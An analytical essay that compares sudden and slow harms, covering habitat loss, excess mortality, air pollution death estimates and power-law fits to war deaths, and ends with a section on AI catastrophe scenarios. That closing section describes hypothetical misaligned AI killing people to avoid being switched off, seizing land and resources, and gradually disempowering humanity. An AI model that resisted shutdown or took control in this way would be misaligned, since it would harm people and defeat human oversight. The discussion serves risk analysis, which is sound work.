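Suppose a species has ten trees scattered at random through a forest. A surveyor walking across the forest will find the first tree, on average, after covering about 9% of the area. A logger clearing the forest from one side will fell the last tree, on average, after clearing about 91%. These figures are consistent, because clearing 91% leaves 9%, the same area the surveyor expects to cover before finding a tree. The backward calculation is therefore right for trees scattered at random.

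Real trees grow in clusters, so the shape of the cleared area matters. Ecologists usually build species-area curves from compact plots. If people clear the middle of a region and leave a ring, the ring touches clusters on every side and contains more species than a compact plot of the same size, so the curve overstates the loss. If they clear from the edges and leave one compact block, the curve should be about right. He, Yang and Hubbell (2012) later studied how the distribution of species and the shape of the cleared area affect the estimate, in *Estimating species extinction rates*. Other ecologists have since reported field cases in which the curve did not overstate the losses. He and Hubbell's claim that it "always" does is probably too strong, but their warning that the estimates can be too high is a good one.

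In a commentary summarised by the University of Copenhagen (2011), the ecologists Carsten Rahbek and Rob Colwell accepted that the corrected estimates are much lower, but held that habitat loss undoubtedly drives extinctions. The dispute also concerns a narrower quantity than extinction debt. Fangliang He and colleagues say the backward calculation estimates imminent extinction, meaning the species that disappear with the cleared land, and not committed extinction. A forest that immediately loses 8% of its species rather than 16% can still have many species whose births no longer replace their deaths.

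### Excess mortality and its baseline

Some human deaths have the same form, and epidemiologists count them as excess mortality, the deaths above the number expected had the cause in question been absent:

excess deaths = observed deaths − expected deaths

The expected number of deaths is a counterfactual, the number of people who would have died without the cause being studied, and every estimate of excess deaths depends on how researchers construct it. For a sudden cause, they can extend the trend from the years just before it. The World Health Organization (WHO), in *Global health gains face threat of reversal* (2026), links an estimated 22.1 million excess deaths to the COVID-19 pandemic from 2020 to 2023, more than three times the number countries officially reported. About 60 million people die in a normal year, so a 1% error in the expected number would change a four-year estimate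 by about 2.4 million, which is large but not enough to hide the pandemic.

The choice of baseline matters more when the added death rate is small or long-lasting. For the Congo, the International Rescue Committee used the average death rate of sub-Saharan Africa as its baseline. The Human Security Report Project, a research group in Canada, objected that the country's death rate had been higher than that before the war. Using its preferred baseline cut the estimate of excess deaths after 2001 by more than half.

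Researchers cannot detect slow harm by extending the recent trend. If an activity has killed 200,000 people a year for twenty years, the average for those years already includes the deaths, so researchers who compare the twenty-first year with that average will find no excess. They need a baseline for a world without the activity, which they have to model because no recent year provides one.

Air pollution is the largest case in which they do this. The model starts with the relative risk RR, the death rate of people who breathe polluted air divided by the rate of otherwise similar people who breathe cleaner air. The share of the deaths among the exposed that researchers attribute to the pollution is then

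attributable share = (RR − 1) / RR

If polluted air raises the rate of fatal heart disease by a third, the relative risk (RR) is 1.33. Of 1,000 heart deaths in a polluted city, pollution would account for 250, or 25%. All 1,000 death certificates would show heart disease, and no doctor could tell which 250 deaths were due to pollution.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as clean air. For smoke from forest and grass fires, *Estimated Global Mortality Attributable to Smoke from Landscape Fires* takes the lowest average smoke level that each place had over any twelve months and averages these minimums across the region. It uses this counterfactual instead of zero smoke because fire is a natural part of the Earth system. With a counterfactual of zero, the estimated number of deaths would have been higher.

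### One year of disasters and one year of polluted air

EM-DAT lists 358 disasters from natural hazards in 2025, which killed 16,607 people. The year had no mega-disaster, and the average for 2005 to 2024 was 57,429 deaths a year. These figures leave out epidemics and industrial accidents.

*State of Global Air 2025* (Health Effects Institute, 2025) estimates that air pollution killed 7.9 million people in 2023, about one in eight of all deaths. That is nearly 140 times the average yearly toll of the disasters. At that rate, air pollution kills about 21,600 people a day, more than the disasters of 2025 killed in the whole year. In less than four months, it kills as many people as weather disasters did from 1970 to 2025, which an AFP count of EM-DAT records, published by SpaceDaily, put at more than 2.3 million.

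EM-DAT's staff acknowledge that its death total for 2025 is too low. Reports of heatwave deaths arrive late, and one provisional study estimates that 16,469 people died from preventable heat exposure in European cities that summer. Adding those deaths would almost double EM-DAT's world total. EM-DAT also records no drought deaths for 2025. Even if the true number of disaster deaths were ten times the twenty-year average, air pollution would still kill more than thirteen times as many people.

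Death counts also give every death equal weight, although air pollution mostly kills older people. Nearly 5 million of the 7.9 million people it killed were over 70. Comparing years of healthy life lost accounts for this difference. The Health Effects Institute estimates that air pollution led to the loss of 232 million such years in 2023. If each of the 57,429 people killed by disasters lost 60 years, a generous assumption, the total would be about 3.4 million. The ratio of air pollution's toll to that of disasters would then fall from about 140 to about 67.

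The estimate of 7.9 million has four ingredients:

- the concentration of pollutants that people breathe, which researchers estimate on a grid of squares about 11 kilometres wide from ground monitors, satellites and atmospheric models;
- functions from epidemiological studies that relate each level of exposure to the added risk of each disease;
- the rates of disease and death in each country;
- the size, age and sex of each population.

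In many countries, death records are the weakest data behind estimates of pollution deaths. WHO reports that countries supplied cause-of-death information for only about a third of the 61 million people who died in 2023. For the rest, modellers have to estimate how many died of heart disease or stroke before they can assign a share to pollution.

The Health Effects Institute gives a 95% uncertainty interval of 6.4 to 9.4 million deaths. Estimates from other teams, or from the same kind of model set up differently, differ by more than the width of this interval.

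| Source | What the figure covers | Deaths in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Health Effects Institute | Outdoor particles, household smoke and ozone, 2023 | 7.9 million |
| WHO | Air pollution, 2021 | 6.6 million |
| Our World in Data's *Data review* | Human-made air pollution only, from a 2019 study | 5.5 million |
| Our World in Data | Fossil fuels only, from the same study | 3.6 million |
| EconoTimes' *Study Estimates 9.43 Million Fewer Annual Deaths Under WHO PM2.5 Target* (2026) | Deaths avoided if 136 low- and middle-income countries met WHO's guideline for fine particles | 9.43 million |

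Differences in what each team counts explain only part of the spread. The Health Effects Institute attributes 1.34 million deaths from outdoor air pollution to fossil fuels, while the 2019 study attributes 3.6 million. The institute also attributes 4.9 million deaths worldwide to outdoor fine particles, about half the 9.43 million that the last study attributes to them in just 136 countries.

*Mortality attributable to ambient air pollution* (Pozzer, Anenberg and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the global estimates and traced most of the differences between them to the exposure functions used and the number of diseases included. For example, *State of Global Air 2025* was the first report in its series to include dementia, which added 626,000 deaths, with an interval from 75,000 to 1.8 million. The 2023 review concluded that the estimates have become more accurate over the decades but no more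 precise.

*Choices Behind Numbers*, a review of European assessments, shows how two defensible choices, the exposure function and the baseline, change the estimated number of deaths from pollution in the same three cities. Using an American study's risk estimates and a clean-air baseline of 10 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre gives 4,375 deaths. Using a European study's risk estimates instead raises the number to 9,234. Keeping the American estimates but lowering the baseline to zero gives 8,211. Making both changes gives 16,965, almost four times the first estimate.

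An uncertainty of that size makes little difference to the comparison with disasters, because a quarter of 7.9 million is still about 34 times the average yearly toll in EM-DAT. It would be very serious for a city weighing the cost of a new law.

A more basic doubt is whether the pollution causes the deaths or only occurs where poor and sick people live. Government policies that reduce pollution in some places help test this. In 2015 China began to ban household coal in some northern villages and subsidise electric or gas heating. Researchers compared townships around Beijing and found that heart attacks fell by 6.6% where the policy's coverage was high. The study covers one disease in one region, but poverty alone would not easily explain the result.

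Air pollution also causes deaths long after exposure. Breathing it in childhood can impair lung growth and lead to chronic lung disease decades later, so some deaths in the 2060s will result from air that children are breathing now. *An estimated 135 million premature deaths linked to fine particulate matter pollution* (2024), a study led from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, gives the total for 1980 to 2020. That is nearly twice the 73 million deaths in Cirillo and Taleb's middle estimate for the Second World War. Some of the particles were natural, such as desert dust, so not all of the 135 million deaths are a side effect of human activity.

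Air pollution has occasionally produced a distinct event. In December 1952 cold, still weather trapped coal smoke over London for five days, and officials soon put the death toll at about 4,000. The Great Smog has a name and dates, and it appears in histories of disaster. The *State of Global Air* estimates use annual average exposure and do not focus on short episodes such as winter smog. Most of the people killed by coal smoke in London that decade died on days when the air was no worse than usual, so their deaths are not part of any event.

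### Earlier names for the idea

Several writers described this kind of harm before catastrophe forecasters took an interest in it. In the 1990s Michael Glantz, an American scientist who studied how societies respond to climate, wrote about "creeping environmental problems", such as soil erosion or the drying of the Aral Sea, in which each day is hardly worse than the last. Soviet planners began diverting the rivers that fed the Aral Sea to grow cotton in about 1960, and within fifty years the sea had shrunk to about a tenth of its former area. Glantz explained that people respond late because they pass through thresholds of awareness. They first notice a change, later see it as a problem, later still recognise a crisis, and only then act. Because these thresholds depend on people's awareness rather than the state of the lake, the recorded start of a creeping problem is often the date when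 somebody noticed it.

In *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor* (2011), the literary scholar Rob Nixon used the term "slow violence" for destruction that happens gradually, out of sight, and over long stretches of time and space. He argues that its victims are mostly poor people with little access to newspapers or courts, and that reporters prefer spectacular events. This matters for event catalogues such as EM-DAT, which compiles its figures partly from media reports. Nixon's term covers more than slow side-effect harm, because he includes the long aftermath of weapons that armies used on purpose. Calling the harm violence also assigns blame, which may be fair for a company that hides the effects of its waste but is harder to apply to a family that cooks over a wood fire.

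In *Complexity, creeping normalcy and conceit* (2019), the philosopher Karin Kuhlemann divides global catastrophic risks into "sexy" and "unsexy" ones. Sexy risks, such as an asteroid impact or a runaway technology, begin suddenly and fit neatly into one field of expertise. Unsexy risks build up gradually from ordinary behaviour, involve many fields, and get much less attention, even from people who study catastrophes. She attributes this neglect to cognitive biases and to the complexity of the gradual risks. Her main example, overpopulation, is contested because the United Nations' 2024 projections show world population peaking in the 2080s and then declining. Air pollution would have been a better example, since it already kills millions of people a year and that figure does not depend on a projection.

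## The argument that event statistics say little about slow harm

A forecaster who has fitted a tail to past wars may want to apply it to harms such as air pollution or habitat loss. If catastrophes above a certain size are rare on the list, the reasoning goes, then slow catastrophes of that size must be rare too. The case against this step has four premises:

1. Statisticians estimate a casualty tail from separate events, each with a size.

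2. Slow side-effect harm supplies such events only if a record-keeper cuts it up arbitrarily.

3. A sample is weak evidence about a process it leaves out, unless both get their large cases from the same mechanism.

4. Slow harm and the events in catalogues get their large cases from different mechanisms.

If all four hold, the casualty tail neither sets a limit on slow harm nor predicts how much of it to expect.

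### Yearly totals need no events

A forecaster can fit a tail distribution without a list of events, as Grilo did with yearly conflict deaths. Air pollution also has a yearly death total, which seems to refute the claim that fitting a tail requires separate events.

The method does produce an exponent for slow harm. Suppose an activity kills 200,000 people in its first year, and the toll grows by 2% a year as the activity expands. Over 50 years, the annual toll rises from 200,000 to about 528,000. With the first year's toll as the threshold, the formula gives a tail exponent a of 2.06. On that estimate, the chance that any one year's toll exceeds two million is under 1%. But if the growth continues, the toll passes two million in the 118th year and stays above it.

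The estimate also depends on when data collection stops. With 100 yearly totals instead of 50, a falls to 1.02 and the chance of a year above two million rises to almost 10%, even though the harm has grown at 2% a year throughout. For a quantity that grows steadily, a is roughly 2 divided by the product of the growth rate and the number of years on record, so it depends as much on the length of the record as on the harm.

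This happens because a tail fit treats its data as independent draws from one unchanging distribution. Shuffling the 50 totals would not change the estimate of a, even though their order is the most useful thing about them, since it shows that the toll rises every year. Wars also strain this assumption, because the deadliest years of the twentieth century came in two runs, 1914–18 and 1939–45. But the yearly toll drops back when a war ends, whereas the toll of a by-product follows the activity that causes it for as long as that activity continues.

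The first premise does need correcting in light of the objection. Strictly, a tail fit needs separate cases that a stable process could have produced independently, and events are the usual source of such cases but not the only one. Yearly totals of conflict deaths come fairly close to meeting this requirement, unlike yearly totals of a slow harm.

### Random gaps and systematic ones

Record-keepers also divide wars into events arbitrarily, but this seems to have little effect on the fitted tail. When Cirillo and Taleb removed conflicts from their list at random, or resampled the death tolls, their tail exponent barely changed, and they write that their results would hold even if they had missed a third of the data. A critic could argue that leaving out a few slow harms would therefore hardly affect the estimate.

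Randomly removing events doesn't change a power law's exponent. If every war has a one-in-ten chance of being left out, the number of wars above 100,000 deaths and the number above one million both shrink by about a tenth. The ratio between them, which is all the exponent describes, stays the same. But the definition of an event excludes nearly all slow harm, whatever its size, so that omission isn't random. Similarly, a survey of road crashes that has randomly lost a tenth of its reports is still a good survey of crashes, but it can't be used to estimate deaths from exhaust fumes.

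Cirillo and Taleb also found that their estimate fails when most of the deleted conflicts come from the top of the list, such as the two world wars, because the shape parameter ξ then falls below 1. Slow harms would be near the top if each were recorded as a single entry. Fine particles in the air, for example, killed about 135 million people between 1980 and 2020. Cirillo and Taleb also accept that gaps in the record change the number of events per century even when the exponent stays the same, so they tested for a steady rate only on conflicts since 1500. Any error in the rate directly affects the forecast.

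A better objection is that some slow harms have clear start and end dates, but those dates mark the activity that causes the harm, not the harm itself. Motorists first bought leaded petrol in 1923, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. A compiler could enter those 98 years as one event without choosing a cutoff. But lead stays in the bones for decades and raises the risk of heart disease, so some deaths from petrol burned in the 1980s have yet to happen. A catalogue of finished activities would also be short, and it would leave out ongoing activities, where forecasters most need help.

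### When one sample can stand in for another

People often learn about one thing from a sample of another. Doctors give teenagers medicines tested on adults, and engineers test scale models of bridges. In the statistics of extremes, the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem seems to justify this, because it holds for a very large class of distributions, whatever process produced the data. The published exponents for wars and natural disasters are also close to each other.

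But the theorem supplies only a family of curves. The forecaster still has to estimate ξ, σ and the rate of events from data on the process being forecast, and estimates from one kind of war do not carry over even to another kind. Clauset and colleagues compared interstate and civil wars since 1946 on the Correlates of War list. The 38 interstate wars averaged 93,334 battle deaths and lasted 2.1 years on average. The 191 civil wars lasted longer, 3.5 years on average, but averaged only 20,858 deaths. Both kinds involve armies, rifles and artillery, and the same researchers counted the dead. Yet Clauset and colleagues conclude that civil wars do not follow Richardson's power law for interstate wars, because the largest civil wars tend to calm down. A forecaster who applied the 30% chance of tenfold growth that fits interstate wars to large civil wars would expect too many enormous ones.

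The exponent also depends on what counts as one event. In *Patterns in Conflict Dynamics in Yemen and Syria*, Abdou and Johnson (2026) fitted power laws to the deaths in single incidents, such as one clash or one airstrike, between 2023 and 2025. The density exponent α was mostly between 2.5 and 3.5, which puts a between 1.5 and 2.5. An incident that reaches a given size in the tail therefore has at most about a 3% chance of being at least ten times as large, a tenth of the chance for a whole interstate war.

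Abdou and Johnson explain their exponents with a model in which groups of fighters merge into larger groups and scatter when they sense danger. When merging dominates, group sizes settle into a power law with α = 2.5 + δ, where δ lies between −1 and 1 and is lower when large groups hold together well, as in a conventional army. In the model, the number of deaths in an incident is proportional, on average, to the size of the group that took part. The model allows exponents from 1.5 to 3.5, a range so wide that few datasets could contradict it, and Abdou and Johnson did not test whether other curves fit as well.

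Even so, their model illustrates what would justify applying one sample's exponent to another. If guerrilla groups everywhere merge and scatter as the model describes, a forecaster has a reason to use old insurgencies to predict new ones. Nothing in the model corresponds to smoke or ploughed land, so it gives no reason to use insurgencies to predict deaths from either.

A similar exponent is weak evidence that two kinds of harm share a mechanism. González-Val (2015), in *War size distribution*, found that random growth in conflicts could produce either a power law or a lognormal curve. If one mechanism can produce two different curves, a forecaster cannot infer the mechanism from the curve.

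### How wars become large

The claim that wars and slow harm grow by different mechanisms can be tested, at least for wars. Clauset and colleagues distinguished three ways a war could become large. It could start with intense fighting, last a long time, or escalate. To separate these possibilities, they used estimates of yearly battle deaths in 299 civil wars and 22 international wars between 1946 and 2008, from a Peace Research Institute Oslo dataset.

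For every pair of consecutive years, they divided the later toll by the earlier one. They call the result an escalation factor, so 10 means that deaths rose tenfold and 0.1 means that they fell to a tenth. The civil wars yielded 1,415 factors. In 44% of cases the factor was exactly 1, but this is probably an artefact, because for some wars the compilers had divided a total evenly among the years. In each further year of fighting, a war's yearly deaths have roughly a 10% chance of doubling and a 1% chance of growing tenfold or more. Falls of the same size are about as likely.

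Repeated escalation raises a war's death toll quickly. A war that kills 1,000 people in its first year, and whose yearly deaths then grow tenfold in each of the next two years, kills 111,000 in three years. At its first-year rate, it would have taken 111 years to kill as many.

Clauset and colleagues then simulated civil wars. For each one they drew a length, a first-year toll and a series of escalation factors at random from the real data, without tuning any parameter. The simulated sizes matched the real ones closely over the whole range. When they removed escalation, so that a war's size was its first-year toll multiplied by its length, the simulation produced too few civil wars with 1,000 to 100,000 battle deaths, and its wars were too small for their length.

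The evidence on interstate wars is less direct, because there were too few yearly figures to simulate them in the same way. Clauset and colleagues instead used the escalation factors of civil wars and compared the results with the 95 interstate wars since 1823. Without escalation, the simulation failed to produce the large wars. It came close with escalation and first-year tolls 20 times those of civil wars, and closer still when each year had two escalation factors instead of one. The multiplier and the second factor were adjustments that improved the fit, so this evidence is weaker than that on civil wars. Clauset and colleagues called escalation a necessary and sufficient explanation of how large wars become large in an early version, but in the abstract that *Science Advances* published in August 2026 they describe it as "a plausible mechanism" for Richardson's law.

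The rival simulation, which leaves out escalation, is a fair description of slow side-effect harm. Air pollution kills about the same number of people each year, and the total builds up over time. Its yearly toll could not grow tenfold in a year, because it is already about an eighth of all deaths. So Clauset and colleagues in effect tested whether wars grow the way slow harm does. They found that interstate wars clearly do not. Civil wars do not either over most of the range, but the simulation did produce about the right number of the very largest ones. Clauset and colleagues think this agreement is misleading, because the simulation also ignores the tendency of large civil wars to calm down.

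The length of a war is a poor guide to how many people it kills. Across 264 civil wars and 95 interstate wars, Clauset and colleagues found that length accounted for about 15% of the variation in the logarithm of battle deaths (r² = 0.15). By 2008 the war between the Ethiopian government and the Oromo Liberation Front had lasted 25 years and killed about 650 people, or about 26 a year, barely above the 25 a conflict needs to count as active. The Chinese civil war killed more than a million people in four years, from 1946 to 1949.

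The 15% figure understates the importance of length because it mixes long, small civil wars with short, large interstate ones. The link is stronger within each kind, with an r² of 0.30 for civil wars and 0.45 for interstate wars, and hardly any interstate war has been both short and very large. Perhaps wars need time to escalate. Some also accumulate deaths at a steady pace. The civil war in Guatemala killed about 2,000 people in most years between 1963 and 1995, though the annual toll reached 10,000 for a few years in the early 1980s.

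A more serious weakness is that the study covers only battle deaths. Many civilians in a war die of hunger and disease, and the number may well depend on how long clinics stay shut and fields stay empty. In the Congo such deaths continued for years after the peace agreement. Cirillo and Taleb's catalogue includes many such deaths, so part of its tail may come from something close to slow harm. The contrast between the two mechanisms is therefore sharper for a list of battle deaths than for a list of total deaths.

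Slow harm arguably compounds too. An activity that grows by 2% a year multiplies its toll every year, as an escalating war does, and over five centuries some activities will have grown far more than others. The sizes in a catalogue of all slow harms since 1500 might well follow a heavy-tailed curve. But growth of 2% a year takes about 116 years to produce a tenfold rise, whereas a war has a 1% chance of growing tenfold in a single year. The curve for slow harms would have its own exponent, which nobody could estimate from a list of wars.

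The difference in mechanism also changes what a forecaster is uncertain about. When Clauset and colleagues simulated hypothetical civil wars in the United States, China, India and Nigeria, most results fell between 1,000 and one million battle deaths. Even an expert who knew the first year's toll exactly could not say much about the total. For air pollution, next year's death toll will almost certainly be close to this year's, but researchers' estimates of that toll differ severalfold.

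### What population records can rule out

The conclusion could still be too strong, because population estimates, as well as wars, are evidence about the past. A harm that killed a large share of humanity would show up in those estimates, however slowly it killed. In the estimates that Cirillo and Taleb use, world population was about 195 million in the year 60, 392 million in 1282, 1.78 billion in 1914 and 2.31 billion in 1939. The clearest fall in that period, in the fourteenth century, came mostly from plague.

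This is good evidence that no slow harm has outpaced births across the whole world for long. Suppose each of the past twenty centuries had the same chance p of a worldwide decline from slow harm, and none happened. The probability of no decline in all twenty is (1 − p)^20, which is 5% when p is about 14%. A forecaster can therefore doubt any estimate much above 14% a century for a harm like those of the past. This limit is only loose, because the calculation treats centuries as independent draws from an unchanging process, and that assumption fails for a trend. The record also could not include a decline that ended in extinction, since nobody would be left to keep it.

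Below that scale, the population record shows very little. World population rose from about 4.4 billion in 1980 to 7.8 billion in 2020. If everyone killed by fine particles in those years had still been alive in 2020, the total would have been less than 2% larger, a difference too small to notice on a population curve.

Older death counts are unreliable even for sudden catastrophes. Historians long estimated the death toll of the An Lushan rebellion from the fall in China's tax census, but Cirillo and Taleb note that the rebellion may have left fewer surveyors and tax collectors to count people.

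Cirillo and Taleb cap the death toll at one world population, which is right for a war of a few years but not for slow harm. A harm that lasts for centuries can kill more people than were alive when it began, because more people are born in the meantime. A cause responsible for a tenth of deaths at today's rate would kill about 600 million people in a century, and no single year would look abnormal.

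Population records can therefore put an upper bound on slow harm, which the tail of the casualty distribution cannot do. But they can rule out only very large harm, and only from activities that already existed. They contain no data on chemicals or machines that people first make next year.

### A 6% forecast and a 239% chance

A discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum shows how the tail of one process's distribution can mislead a forecaster about another process. In *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, Michael Dickens (2024) explained why he wanted to donate to groups that work on AI policy. On 20 November 2024, Vasco Grilo asked him in the comments how likely he thought human extinction was over the next ten years. Dickens gave off-the-cuff estimates of a 30% chance that AI causes extinction at some point and perhaps a 20% chance of superintelligent AI within ten years.

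Grilo multiplied the two to get a 6% chance of extinction in the decade, and checked this figure against data on war deaths. Power laws fitted to battle deaths, he wrote, have a mean tail index of 1.60, so a death toll has a 0.1^1.60, or 2.51%, chance of becoming ten times as large. Extinction is ten times the loss of 10% of humanity, so the chance of losing at least 10% would have to be 0.06/0.0251 = 2.39, or 239%. Since no probability can exceed 100%, he concluded that the 6% was far too high.

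Dickens accepted the arithmetic but rejected the power-law model, because he thought a superintelligent AI would most likely kill either everyone or no one, and such outcomes do not follow a power law. He thought power laws were often a decent fit for mixtures of many kinds of event, such as mass deaths from all causes. He put the chance that AI kills about 10% of people in the next ten years at around one in a thousand.

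The arithmetic contains a mistake that neither of them mentioned. The 1.60 comes from *How bad could a war get?*, an essay by Stephen Clare and Rani Martin. Martin found six papers and a book that fitted power laws to battle deaths, with exponents from 1.35 to 1.74 and a mean of 1.60. The essay gives the power law as P(x) ∝ x^(−α) and adds that the mean is infinite when α is below 2. Both statements fit the density exponent, so the corresponding value of a is 0.60. In a comment on the essay, a reader suggested adding "tail index" before the estimates. Many statisticians reserve that term for a, so the label may have caused the confusion.

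Two other results suggest that a is below 1. Clare and Martin report that the political scientist Bear Braumoeller gave any new war a 1 in 200 chance of being twice as bad as the Second World War and a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing eight billion people. If he meant battle deaths, the second toll is about 240 times the first, but the probability falls only about 17-fold, so a is about 0.5. If a were 1.60, the probability would fall more than 6,000-fold. Independently, González-Val's *War Size Distribution* (2014), an earlier version of his paper, reported that the Pareto exponent of war sizes, another name for a, was always less than 1.

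With the right exponent, the implied chance of losing at least 10% of humanity is 0.06/0.251, or about 24%.

| Exponent in the calculation | a | Chance of a tenfold larger toll | Implied chance of losing at least 10% of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.60, misread as a | 1.60 | 2.5% | 239% |
| α = 1.60, the mean | 0.60 | 25% | 24% |
| α = 1.35, the lowest estimate | 0.35 | 45% | 13% |
| α = 1.74, the highest estimate | 0.74 | 18% | 33% |

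None of the corrected figures is impossible, so the contradiction disappears. Grilo could try to revive it, because he also argues that real tails fall faster than a power law as the toll nears the whole population. A faster fall would raise the implied chance of a 10% loss above 24%. That chance would pass 100% only if extinction were at least 17 times less likely than a 10% loss, rather than four times. Cirillo and Taleb's stretched scale gives a tail that bends this way, and on their fit a 99% loss is about 11 times less likely than a 10% loss. A 6% chance of the larger loss would then imply a roughly 64% chance of the smaller one, which is high but possible.

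The disagreement about the shape of the curve remains, since the corrected power law gives outcomes between a 10% loss and extinction a chance of about 18%, while Dickens gives that range about 0.1%. Fitting more curves to battle deaths cannot settle which is right, because that depends on whether AI catastrophes come from a process like the one that makes wars large. Dickens's objection in effect applies the argument's third premise to a sudden catastrophe instead of a slow one. He is justified in setting the war data aside, but doing so doesn't support his own figures.

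Grilo had fitted a power law to forecasts of small AI catastrophes and estimated a 0.004% chance of extinction from an AI malfunction before 2100. Dickens replied that even someone with 99% confidence in that model would get most of their estimated risk from the other 1%. If the other 1% goes to a model with a 6% chance of extinction, the combined estimate is about 0.064%, sixteen times Grilo's figure. The same holds for any process that a catalogue leaves out. A forecaster who is nearly sure that the tail covers everything important still has to estimate the risk from everything else, and that risk can make up most of the total.

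### Without the tail

The argument removes a reason to think slow harm is rare, but it isn't evidence that slow harm is likely, or larger than the casualty tail suggests, because the catalogues leave out mild slow harms as well as terrible ones. Slowness can also keep a harm small by giving people time to notice it and act, as China did when it began to replace household coal in its northern villages.

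A forecaster might put a 2% chance on some slow harm killing a tenth of humanity this century, only because the tail of the distribution of war deaths gives about that figure. If she accepts the argument, she should stop relying on the tail, but she has no reason yet to raise or lower her estimate. For that, she needs evidence about the activity causing the harm: how many people it harms each year, how fast that number is changing, and what might stop it.

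## Would harm from a misaligned AI be slow or sudden?

Forecasters can estimate how many people coal smoke will kill from the effects of past coal use. They have no comparable record of mass harm from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its makers or users did not intend. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) collects past cases that people use as analogies for a catastrophe from superhuman AI, but still calls such AI "in a real sense unprecedented". Forecasters therefore argue from scenarios, and they often conflate three that would unfold at different speeds.

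### Attack, expansion and displacement

In an attack, a misaligned AI harms people on purpose because they are in its way. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh retells Nick Bostrom's example of an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which kills people so they cannot switch it off. An attack like this has a start date and a death toll, so an event catalogue could include it.

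In indifferent expansion, one or more AIs take over land, energy or institutions that people depend on, in order to use them for something else. Harm to people is a by-product, as it would be if an AI covered farmland with solar panels and the people who ate from that land starved.

AI can displace people without being misaligned. Companies and governments replace people with AI systems that do what their owners ask, and people gradually lose their income and their say in how society works. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this kind of gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, treats it as the default outcome even if developers align AI with its users, unless something faster goes wrong first.

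Indifferent expansion is the closest of these to habitat loss. The farmer and the AI both want the land for something else, the harm grows with the converted area, and nobody can name the day it happened. Displacement is more like what happened to horses. Nate Soares points out in *But why would the AI kill us?* that the number of horses fell dramatically after the car arrived, and that the remaining horses are alive because some people enjoy having them. The number fell without anyone having to attack the horses, because owners stopped paying to feed and breed animals they no longer needed.

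The comparison with animals fails because people, unlike birds losing their forest to farming, can notice what is happening to them, organise against it and go to court. They can also bargain, as long as they have labour, land or votes that somebody wants.

AI-run industry might also expand much faster than farming did. Suppose it occupies 1% of the world's farmland. If its area grows by 3% a year, it reaches 10% after about 78 years and 100% after another 78. If its area doubles every year, each of those steps takes a little over three years. A government that waited until 10% of the land was gone would have about 78 years to respond in the slow case, but less than one parliamentary term in many countries in the fast case.

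The scenarios also differ in how they end. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish human extinction from irreversible collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment, in which people lose their influence for good but may stay alive and even prosperous. Disempowerment would never show up in a death toll. They also argue that, however terrible the disaster, anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why survival and adaptation would fail everywhere, since people live all over the world in very different conditions.

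### Small harms and a triggering event

Kasirzadeh uses "decisive hypothesis" for the conventional view that one abrupt event will end humanity or cripple it permanently. Her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, is that many smaller disruptions wear down society's ability to recover until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

Her illustration is set in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets, and riots follow. People no longer trust what they hear, which makes order harder to restore. Governments have too many problems at home to cooperate,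 and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

An event catalogue might record a gradual catastrophe as a blackout or a war, with a start date and a toll, but leave out the years of damage that made the toll so high. A forecaster who looked up earlier blackouts would find far smaller tolls and have no reason to expect one this deadly.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh compares accumulative risk to a financial crisis. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. A bank in difficulty could borrow from another, so individual failures did not lead to stricter rules, and the system seemed robust until reserves fell too low. If harm from AI accumulates in the same way, society may absorb every accident until it is too weak to absorb the next one, and the accidents that some people hope will frighten governments into acting may not do so in time.

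Vredenburgh also explains why a precautionary rule may not help. Each new AI system adds a little risk and a clear benefit, so a regulator who judges the systems one at a time could approve all of them, even if the total risk is unacceptable.

One objection to Kasirzadeh's scenario is that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites the COVID-19 pandemic, which began in one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that a shock can reach every country, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it is poor evidence that a connected world cannot repair the damage. Her scenario is also not purely about misaligned AI, since criminals and governments cause much of the damage with AI tools that work as they intend.

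### When institutions no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the most detailed account of displacement. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems cannot run without human work. Workers have received about 60% of US economic output for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of output. If AI does the work, income no longer goes mainly to workers, and they have less influence over what companies produce.

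AI could replace human workers and decision-makers without anyone planning it. A firm that insists on human decisions may lose to faster competitors. Companies can copy a trained AI but not a trained person, and they pay social contributions for workers but not for software. As people stop learning skills that AI is about to acquire, replacing them becomes even more attractive.

The early stages could feel like a boom. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise as AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them.

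States depend on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gave governments a reason to educate them and extend their rights. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of governments that live on taxes from AI companies. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, but a government might build automated weapons that never refuse. Oil is an imperfect precedent, however, because institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one for more than half a century.

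Culture has a similar safeguard, because a belief that ruins the community that holds it tends to disappear along with that community. But if AI systems can spread beliefs among themselves, a harmful belief no longer depends on people surviving. Tom Davidson calls this a great point in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, his rough notes on the paper.

These changes could also reinforce one another. If AI takes most jobs, an obvious remedy is for the state to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But citizens would then depend on the state for food, and the state would no longer need their taxes.

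Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may grow richer while controlling less and less of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Absolute disempowerment could happen if AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Displacement would then become indifferent expansion, and the harm would resemble habitat loss.

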